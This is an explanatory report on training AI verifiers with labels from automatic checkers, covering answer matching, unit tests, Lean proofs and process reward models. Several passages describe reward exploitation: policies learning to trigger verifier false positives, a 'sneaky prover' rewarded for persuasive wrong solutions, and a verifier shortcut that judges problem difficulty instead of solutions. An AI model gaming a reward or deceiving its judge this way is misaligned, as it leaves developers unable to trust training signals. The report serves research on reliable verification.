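# Automatically checked answers, tests and proofs as training labels for AI verifiers

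## How a program's verdict becomes training data for a judge

In language-model research, a verifier is a model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and estimates whether the solution is correct. Training one requires many solutions already marked right or wrong. For most questions, researchers have to pay people to mark the solutions, but for some, a short program can do it by comparing the final answer with a stored one, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof. A team at OpenAI trained the first verifier of this kind in 2021, on grade-school maths, and others have since extended the method to code and to proofs written in ordinary language.

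The aim is to train a judge that can assess solutions the program cannot check. A program that compares answers needs a stored answer for each problem, whereas a verifier needs only the problem and the solution. Only experiments can show whether a verifier trained on problems with stored answers is also accurate on problems without them.

In this report, a checker is a program that returns a correctness verdict by a fixed procedure, and a verifier is a trained model, which the literature also calls a judge or a reward model. Papers often use "verifier" for both, which causes confusion.

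### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares a solution's final answer with a stored one, called the reference answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The reference answer is 6. The checker extracts the final answer from a solution, puts it into a standard form and compares it with 6. A pass means only that the two answers agree under the checker's rules, because the checker doesn't examine the working. A solution that adds four to two and gets 6 passes, as does one that counts 96 cookies and divides by 16. The checker can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a checker that compares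 strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, although they are equal. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers and accepts those that match the error.

For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests call it with (2, 5) and (1, 3). A program that always returns its second argument passes both tests, even though it would wrongly return 2 on (5, 2). Passing shows only that the program is correct on the tested inputs. A correct program can also fail if a test's expected output is wrong.

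Formal proof checking gives a much stronger verdict. Lean is a programming language in which one can write a mathematical statement and its proof precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every inference. The statement that n + 0 = n for every natural number n has a one-word proof, `rfl`, because the two sides are equal by definition. When the kernel accepts this proof, it verifies the statement for infinitely many values of n, which no set of tests could do.

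The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem or that the original problem was sound. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) follows a problem from ordinary language to a Lean statement, then to a proof, then to the kernel, and finds mathematical certainty only at the last step. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists some ways the statement can fail to match the problem, such as an omitted hypothesis, a wrongly encoded object or a weakened conclusion. If someone sets out to formalise "there are infinitely many primes" but writes "there is a prime greater than 100", the kernel will accept a very short, valid proof of the weaker claim. So a person still has to read the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a division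 of labour in which human readers compare the statement with the intended claim and the kernel checks the proof line by line.

### From verdict to training set

Cobbe and colleagues set out the basic procedure, and later work varies it. They fine-tuned a language model, which they called the generator, on problems with reference answers until it could write passable solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made the generator's solutions to a given problem too alike. Then they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, with enough randomness that the solutions differed. A verifier learns from the contrast between right and wrong solutions, so it learns little from a problem whose samples are all right or all wrong.

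Next, the checker marked every solution. Each record in the verifier's training set contains the problem, the solution and the label. For Beth's cookies, the records might look like this.

| Solution | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | correct |
| 4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | incorrect |
| 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | correct |

The verifier's input should not include the reference answer, which is needed only to create the label. The verifier must then learn to predict the label from the problem and the solution alone, so it can later run on problems that have no reference answer.

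Training moves the verifier's estimate p, the probability that the solution is correct, towards the label r, which is 1 or 0. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]. For a solution with label 1, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so the loss penalises confident mistakes most. For the solution in the last row of the table, it pushes the verifier towards approving nonsense. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and that the labels count them as correct.

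After training, the most common use of the verifier on new problems is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) also uses best-of-N to compare verifiers, by counting how often the chosen solution has the correct final answer. This count requires reference answers, so researchers usually test a judge on problems that have them, even if it is meant for problems that don't. Its performance on problems without reference answers is therefore an extrapolation.

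### Rewarding, matching and judging

A checker's verdict can also bypass the verifier and train the model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning, that model is the policy. It samples solutions, each solution receives a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward solutions more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the core of the update as

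Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

where πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy with weights θ writes a in situation s. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make a more likely, and Ψ is a score that sets the size and sign of the move. In a widely used variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the score compares each solution with others to the same problem. If one solution in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct solution then scores 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, before a rescaling by the group's standard deviation. If all four pass, or all four fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

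Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker's verdict as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name for a setup in which a verification function replaces the learned reward model of earlier methods. *ReSyn* (2026) defines the reward as r = V(a), which is 1 if the checker V accepts the solution a and 0 otherwise, sometimes with a small addition for correct formatting. This process trains a model to write solutions and does not train a judge.

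Two kinds of model judge solutions, and they differ in what they receive. An answer-matching model is a language model that receives the response and the reference answer and decides whether they agree. A simple rule fails to match differently worded answers such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes", as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) notes, but most language models can recognize the match. A verifier receives no reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes judging with a reference answer as R(q, gt, r) and judging without one as R(q, r), where q is the question, gt the reference answer and r the response. To judge a solution to the problem about Beth's cookies, an answer-matching model checks whether "six cookies each" agrees with 6, while a verifier has to follow the arithmetic, solve the problem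 itself, or rely on features that tend to accompany correct solutions.

Published papers use "verifier" both for models that see the reference answer and for models that don't. The "model-based verifiers" of Gupta and Joshi judge a response against a reference, while V and colleagues describe verification as scoring without access to the true labels. A verifier's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was given the answer.

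### Forms of verifier

An outcome reward model is a verifier trained on one correct-or-incorrect label per whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained the original example, before the name existed. Such a model often estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution is correct, and training copies the solution's label onto every token, including those before any mistake. Lightman and colleagues use the estimate at the final token as the solution's score.

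A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, trained the model to predict the marks, and multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct to score the whole solution. Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.16, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. A final-answer checker cannot supply these marks directly. V and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which a model continues from a given step several times and the step counts as correct if a continuation reaches the reference answer within a fixed number of attempts. This needs no human marks, but it measures whether the right answer is still within reach rather than whether the step is sound, and a model can sometimes recover from an unsound step.

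Both of these usually output numbers, whereas a generative verifier writes its verdict as text, usually after some written reasoning about the solution. Researchers can still get a score from it, for instance from the probability that the model assigns to the word for "correct". Developers can train a generative verifier to judge whole solutions with only one label per solution, because they can reward or keep the written checks that reach the same verdict as the checker.

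### Errors, and errors worth exploiting

A false positive is the acceptance of an incorrect solution, and a false negative is the rejection of a correct one. The terms apply to checkers and verifiers alike. Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

ρ⁺ = P(accept | incorrect), ρ⁻ = P(reject | correct)

Both depend on what "correct" means, which the designer decides. The solution 4 + 2 = 6 should pass if the goal is a correct final answer, but passing it is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning. An answer-matching checker can therefore be nearly faultless at judging final answers and quite unreliable at judging reasoning.

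Some false positives do more harm than others when a policy is training on the reward. Each update makes rewarded outputs more likely, whether or not they deserved the reward. Suppose a verifier tends to approve solutions that open with a confident phrase. If the policy occasionally writes that phrase, the update will reinforce it, and wrong solutions will earn rewards more and more often. A false positive that a policy can learn to trigger this way is an exploitable error. Checkers have errors too, and researchers have planted some on purpose to see how a policy responds.

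### A label that persuasion cannot change

A frozen verifier stays fixed while a policy trains against it, so any error the policy learns to exploit goes uncorrected. The alternative is a co-trained verifier, which developers retrain on the policy's new outputs, but they need labels for those outputs. If the labels came from the verifier itself, or from another model that can be fooled in the same ways, a wrong but persuasive solution would be labeled correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept it with more confidence.

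This cannot happen in the same way with a checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a verifier alongside a policy called the prover. They instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and they reward the sneaky prover for writing incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. In its basic form, the verifier's loss compares the verifier's score v(x, z) for each solution z to a problem x with an indicator that equals 1 if the final answer in z matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A grader built on SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program, computes the indicator.

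The prover can raise the verifier's score v(x, z) by writing more persuasively, but this has no effect on the grader, which rejects an answer of 5 when the reference answer is 6. Every wrong solution that deceives the verifier therefore becomes a training example labeled "incorrect". The higher the verifier scored that solution, the larger the loss and the stronger the correction.

The protection is limited to what the program checks. If it checks only the final answer, it will mark a solution correct even when the reasoning is wrong and the answer is right by luck. A prover could also, in principle, learn to exploit a flaw in the grader, such as a mistake in how it reads answers. But that would require an error in the program's fixed rules, which gives the prover less opportunity than a judge that can be swayed by good prose.

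### What a label costs

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 100 samples for each give about 750,000 labelled solutions that nobody had to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that a human preference label, a judgement on which of two responses is better, costs between $0.10 and $0.70 and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. At those prices, 750,000 labels would cost between $75,000 and $525,000. This is only a rough comparison, because judging whether a solution is correct is a different task from choosing between two responses.

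Harder material is more expensive to label because fewer people can judge it, and even expert labels contain errors. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs written by language models. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers infer from this that a single judge errs about 5% of the time. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate a computer, three people labelled each recorded run that passed an initial filter, and the whole effort took roughly 800 hours.

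Checkers also depend on human labour. People have to write the reference answers, tests or formal statements, and Cobbe and colleagues relied on human writers for all 8,500 of their problems. But this work is done only once per problem, and a reference answer can then label any number of solutions. This matters most for a co-trained verifier, which needs a fresh batch of labels each time the policy changes. People are still needed to label work that no program can check. Lightman and colleagues could label whole solutions automatically, but they found no simple way to do the same for individual steps, and their process reward model required 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions.

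## Grade-school maths: verifiers trained on final answers

The problems in GSM8K take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues expected a bright middle-school student to be able to solve all of them, but the language models of 2021 could not. Fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, helped, but scores rose slowly as models grew. On a naive extrapolation, a fine-tuned model would have needed 10¹⁶ parameters (adjustable weights) to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest model they tried, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. But a model that usually gets a problem wrong may still get it right once in 100 attempts, and a verifier only has to pick out that attempt.

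The verifier trained in a single pass through about 750,000 solutions, each labelled only by whether its final answer was correct. It also kept learning to predict the next word of the solutions, which made it better at judging them. For each test problem, it chose one of 100 new solutions.

### The gain, and the data it needed

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so the verifier improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. It did not save computation, however, because the verifier chose from 100 solutions, while the larger model wrote only one. If the computation needed to write a solution grows in proportion to model size, 100 solutions from the small model take over three times as much as one from the large model, even without counting the verifier's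 share. These scores have since been surpassed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 96.7% on GSM8K with only a majority vote over eight solutions.

With few training problems, the verifier gave no advantage over fine-tuning. All 100 solutions to a problem share one reference answer, so a verifier can reduce its training loss by memorising that the answer to the problem about Beth's cookies is 6, without following the arithmetic. That doesn't help it on a new problem. Cobbe and colleagues believe that on small datasets verifiers memorise answers faster than they learn what correct reasoning looks like. Their larger verifiers needed fewer problems than the smaller ones to overtake fine-tuning. The 750,000 labels in the full set are based on only 7,500 answers, so they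 carry less information than their number suggests.

### Clues to what the verifier learned

Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that scores a solution once, at the end, with one that gives a score after every token. Scoring every token is harder because the verifier has to predict the outcome from a partial solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better, and it was still improving when the other had begun to overfit. The researchers hypothesise that scoring every token pushes a verifier to judge the reasoning throughout, instead of memorising final answers.

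Another experiment in the paper weakens that explanation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which discourages memorising. With 20% dropout, the verifier that gave a single score did about as well as the one that scored every token. The advantage of scoring every token may therefore have come from general resistance to overfitting rather than closer attention to the steps.

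Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and the small verifier was still very effective. They took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking them thoroughly. The result has other possible explanations. A large generator writes more correct solutions, which makes any verifier's task easier, and checking a solution may take less ability than writing one.

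Giving the 6-billion-parameter verifier more solutions to choose from produced clearer evidence of shallow judgement. Performance rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then fell. More candidates would never hurt performance with a perfect verifier, but an imperfect one occasionally gives a wrong solution a very high score, and each extra candidate is another chance for this to happen. If, for example, one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every correct solution, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% among 100 candidates and about 96% among 3,200. Sampling and selection were enough to find these errors, even though nobody had trained the generator to fool the verifier. Taking a vote among the answers of the highest-scoring candidates improved performance further, and the best number to include was three to five out of 100 candidates, or about 30 out of 3,200.

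### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the verifier's errors come from its labels, which count a lucky solution such as 4 + 2 = 6 as correct. Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a coat costs $50, a shop takes 20% off, and delivery costs $10. The customer pays $50 − $10 + $10 = $50. A solution that overlooks both the discount and the delivery charge gives $50 too, so it is also labelled correct.

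Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of a model reaching a correct answer with a wrong explanation. The problem asks how many masks a man uses in two days if he changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but its explanation for the second step was that "there are 2 days in a day". To measure how often this happens, they asked people to check the reasoning behind correct answers. For a model fine-tuned on written solutions, with the final answer chosen by majority vote, 11.4% of the correct answers had at least one wrong step in their reasoning.

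A verifier doesn't necessarily copy these false labels. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution with a correct final answer but a faulty explanation, and their verifier gave it a low score. This is a false negative by the final-answer standard, although the reasoning deserved a low score. They picked the example by hand, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. It is plausible, though, because a faulty step in a grade-school problem usually leads to a wrong answer. Most training solutions with a faulty step are therefore labelled "incorrect", and a verifier that learns this pattern will also give low scores to faulty solutions that reach the right answer.

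### Human labels for each step

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether labelling individual steps would work better, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. For the outcome reward model, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and labelled them by final answer. For the process reward model, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. On test problems, the researchers chose among 96 solutions by a vote weighted by each verifier's scores.

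| Method of choosing the solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning behind a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Either verifier more than halved the share of correct answers with bad reasoning, and the difference between the two is too small to mean much. The raters who checked the steps often disagreed. The 4.4% figure falls to 0.6% if only errors that both raters saw are counted, and rises to 8.3% if errors that either saw are counted. The process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model, since 1,560 solutions were too few to train it from scratch. The experiment therefore compares final-answer labels alone with final-answer labels plus a modest number of step labels.

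More surprisingly, the outcome reward model's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Part of this gap might be an artefact, because a solution that goes wrong at step five is labelled "incorrect" even at step one, when no verifier can foresee the mistake. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar result when they looked only at the last step. They suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's. They also warn that the result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

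Two policies were trained, both starting from a model prompted with five worked examples. The first was trained on those of its own solutions that passed the final-answer check. The second was trained on those of its own solutions that an outcome reward model scored highest, and this verifier was retrained after each round. When an outcome reward model also selected each policy's final solutions, 12.4% of the first policy's correct answers came from wrong reasoning, compared with 5.5% of the second's. Training against the verifier thus produced better reasoning than training against the checker directly, even though the verifier had learned about correctness only from the checker's verdicts.

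Lightman and colleagues returned to the question six months later with GPT-4 and the much harder MATH dataset of competition problems. Their human step labels, released as PRM800K, cover solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the most of the labellers' time, they mainly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best process reward model so far. Each of these solutions had to contain at least one error that the model had missed. So even this human labelling relied heavily on a final-answer checker to find the solutions most worth labelling. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer.

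In this experiment, the process reward model clearly outperformed the outcome reward model. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent school and competition exams in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

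These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as in PRM800K, and the two sets didn't overlap. PRM800K consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training an outcome reward model on PRM800K alone would also have been unfair, since nearly all the labels would have been "incorrect".

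Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step, up to the first mistake, from the large model;
- one label per solution from the large model, "correct" only if it found no bad step;
- one label per solution from the final-answer check.

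Step labels gave the best verifier at every size of training set, followed by whole-solution labels from the large model and then final-answer labels. The large model can reject solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but the answer checker can't, so the gap between these two kinds of whole-solution label shows how much such solutions harm training. Step labels have a further advantage because they show where the mistake is. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so labelling a whole solution "incorrect" gives a verifier little information. The weakness of this design is that the large model, which supplies both the step labels and the better whole-solution labels, also makes mistakes. It once accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour when there were ten.

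The two teams' results are compatible. Uesato and colleagues had compared a little step supervision with a lot of outcome supervision, and Lightman and colleagues point out that these perform about equally well in their own data. On the easiest fifth of the problems, they also found that the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, the same weakness that had appeared beyond 400 candidates in 2021. The process reward model did not get worse.

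### Step labels from sampled continuations

To avoid the cost of human step labels, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, derived step labels from final answers by sampling continuations. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model called the completer finishes the solution N times from the step in question, and if K of the N continuations reach the reference answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

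soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The first step of the problem about Beth's cookies is "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". If the completer continues from there eight times and reaches the correct answer, 6, in six of them, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The two wrong answers may come from mistakes in later steps rather than in the step being labelled. The same process is repeated for every other step, so a five-step solution requires 40 continuations. Shao and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with no human step labels.

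Now suppose the first step is "4 + 2 = 6 dozen", which is wrong. The completer may carry the error forward and get 4.5. But it may also flag the mistake and start again, ignore the step and solve the problem from the original question, or make a second error that cancels the first. A completer that has memorised the answer could reach it from almost any step. If just one of eight completions reaches the correct answer, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1.

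Sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to get a positive hard label. If a completer recovers from a wrong step with probability q, the chance of a positive label is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ for N continuations. With q = 0.1, this is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. More continuations do help label correct steps on hard problems. If the completer succeeds from a correct step 30% of the time, the step has a 24% chance of getting a hard label of 0 at N = 4, but only 6% at N = 8. Shao and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate at higher values, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as N increased.

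*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same binomial model to show that positive labels are least reliable when few of the continuations succeeded. Yet when Zhang and colleagues counted such steps as wrong, by requiring more than one success in eight for a positive label, the resulting verifiers got worse, and higher thresholds made them worse still. One success in eight may mean a sound step on a hard problem or a bad step that the completer repaired, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

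In 2023, Shao and colleagues tested their verifier by having it choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, counting only whether the final answer was correct. It scored 93.2% on GSM8K and 44.5% on MATH, against 91.8% and 40.4% for an outcome reward model. It also beat a verifier trained on PRM800K. They thought this was because their dataset was four times larger and because PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models they were testing.

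### Sampled, model and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, used the same method and found that it worked less well than they had hoped. They trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers on step labels from different sources and tested each on best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. Best-of-8 selection counts correct final answers across seven benchmarks. In ProcessBench, a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

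| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

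Human labels gave by far the best average at finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset. On grade-school problems, however, the larger set of sampled labels did best. The sampling method breaks down as problems get harder, with verifiers both failing to locate errors and rejecting correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on the new sampled labels located the error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and approved only 54.4% of flawless ones, compared with 29.8% and 86.3% with human labels. This would be expected if the completer often fails even from a correct step.

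The four verifiers rank quite differently by best-of-8 accuracy, although the differences are small and none beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a verifier that rejects it may lose a point. The researchers tested this on 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step. The verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. The earlier win over PRM800K was measured by best-of-N, so it is weak evidence that the winning verifier was judging steps.

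Several published process reward models behaved much like outcome reward models. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer. A large outcome reward model nearly matched the Qwen team's best process reward model at choosing the best of eight solutions (68.9 against 69.3), but did much worse on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step (38.9 against 78.3).

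To train that best model, Zhang and colleagues combined two kinds of labels, keeping a solution only if the sampled continuations and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. In a trial on the 860,000 samples, about 40% survived, and training on those worked about as well as training on the judge's labels for all of them. The filter makes the checker less independent, because a label is now kept only if a language model agrees with it. The resulting verifier was also not the best judge available at the time. The model o1-mini, which reasons in text before answering, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without any training for the task.

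Work in 2026 has mostly tried to repair or avoid sampled labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for inflated scores on wrong steps, which it calls "reflection-induced overestimation". It also refines the labels repeatedly, because they depend on which model did the sampling. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses no continuations and trains a step verifier directly from whole-solution labels, assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. Right answers from wrong reasoning violate that assumption, so the researchers deliberately added false "correct" labels. With 20% noise, the average ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter verifier fell only from 64.31 to 61.95. That is well above the 56.5 for human labels in the table, but the underlying models differ, so the gap can't be credited to the labels. *Unsupervised Process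 Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor final answers.

A step verifier that works for selecting solutions can still fail as a training reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic quirks in the verifier without reasoning any better. Shao and colleagues had earlier found that, before reinforcement learning, their verifier chose better solutions to MATH problems than a majority vote did (37.3% against 35.1%). After they trained the policy on step scores from the same frozen verifier, the policy was stronger, but the majority vote did better than the verifier (42.3% against 41.1%). They concluded that the original verifier was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy, and left retraining it to future work.

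## Verifiers that write out their checks: GenRM and Heimdall

A generative verifier can redo a solution's calculations in writing before judging it, which an outcome reward model that only outputs a score cannot do. However, a final-answer checker doesn't provide examples of good written checks to train the verifier on. Researchers have either trained the verifier on model-written checks that reach the right verdict, or rewarded it for right verdicts and let it develop its own checks.

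### GenRM: the verdict as a predicted word

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, took the first approach and called their method GenRM. In its simplest form, the model receives a problem x, a solution y and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written I below. Training makes "Yes" more likely after correct solutions and "No" more likely after incorrect ones. The score of a new solution is the probability the model assigns to "Yes":

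r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The verdict comes from the same word predictor that writes ordinary text, so one model can learn to judge solutions and to write them. The training loss adds the two tasks together:

L = L(verify) + λ L(solve)

L(verify) is the loss on the verdicts, L(solve) is the loss on the text of correct solutions, and λ sets the balance between them. Adding correct solutions to the training data improved verification on every task tested, although adding too many made it worse.

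A second version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), writes a rationale before its verdict. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, write the rationales. They showed Gemini a reference solution, meaning any sampled solution with the correct final answer, which made errors easier to find. They then discarded the rationales whose verdict didn't match the checker's label. This filter alone would have kept many worthless rationales, because a model that guesses is right half the time. The verifier never saw the reference solutions.

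GenRM-CoT judges a solution by writing several rationales, 32 by default, and averaging the probability it assigns to "Yes" after each one. If three rationales end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the solution scores 0.4.

One GSM8K problem shows how rationales can help a verifier catch errors. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. A solution overlooks "each" and puts the price of the pair at $8. An outcome reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999, while GenRM-CoT gave it 0.0015. In its rationale, GenRM-CoT recalculated the price as $16 and compared that with the solution's $8.

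### Trained on easy problems, tested on hard ones

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems by itself. This rose to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter GenRM-CoT verifier chose among several of its solutions. The version without rationales did about as well as an outcome reward model or slightly better, so most of GenRM-CoT's advantage came from the written reasoning rather than from expressing the verdict as a word. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse than the smaller trained verifiers when prompted to judge solutions with 32 rationales each.

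The researchers also took verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and tested them on the competition problems in MATH. Choosing among 32 solutions, GenRM-CoT raised the share of problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. It matched the outcome reward model's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. The researchers ran the same kind of test on maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

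| MMLU subject | No verifier | Outcome reward model | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Labels from easy problems clearly helped on harder ones, but most of the gain came from using a trained verifier of any kind. Written reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects.

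The verifier's scores were also less decisive on unfamiliar material. In one MATH problem, a solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, but the constant should be −13. GenRM-CoT found the mistake in one rationale, but its average score across 32 rationales was 0.438, so it probably accepted the solution in many of them. The outcome reward model gave the same solution 0.827.

Better rationales seem to make a large difference. For two word-manipulation tasks, a program wrote flawless rationales for the training data. The verifier, trained on lists of two to four words, raised average performance on lists of five and six words from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect verifier would have raised it.

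### Heimdall: a reward for agreeing with the checker

GenRM's verifier learns by imitation, which ties it to the quality of the rationales it copies. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, argue that good rationales are hard to produce if the model writing them is itself poor at verification. Working at ByteDance, they used reinforcement learning instead. Their verifier, Heimdall, reasons at length about a solution and ends with 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". If y is the checker's label and y′ is Heimdall's verdict, the reward is

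R(y, y′) = 1 if y = y′, and −1 otherwise

The reward depends only on the verdict, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tended to precede right verdicts.

Heimdall's training problems came from maths competitions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a checker labelled them by their final answers. Heimdall received only the summary at the end of each solution.

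Shi and Jin tested Heimdall on solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A wrong argument rarely produces the right number by chance, so final-answer labels are fairly reliable. On AIME 2024, Heimdall's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, while its written checks grew longer. It passed o1-mini's score of 80.9% in fewer than 20 training steps. A majority vote over 64 checks of each solution raised accuracy to 97.5%.

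The researchers used AIME 2024 to decide which version of the model to keep, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. The model's accuracy with repeated checks was 96.0% on AIME 2025. Each exam has only 30 problems, although they sampled 64 solutions to each. Accuracy was about 90% on AIME 2025 solutions by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The difficulty shortcut

A verifier can sometimes earn a perfect reward without reading the solutions. Suppose the training set has 1,000 problems with 16 solutions each. On 500 easy problems every solution is correct, and on 500 hard ones every solution is wrong. A verifier that outputs 1 for every solution to an easy problem and 0 for every solution to a hard one is always right, but it has only learned to recognise hard problems, perhaps from their length or topic, and hasn't learned to check solutions.

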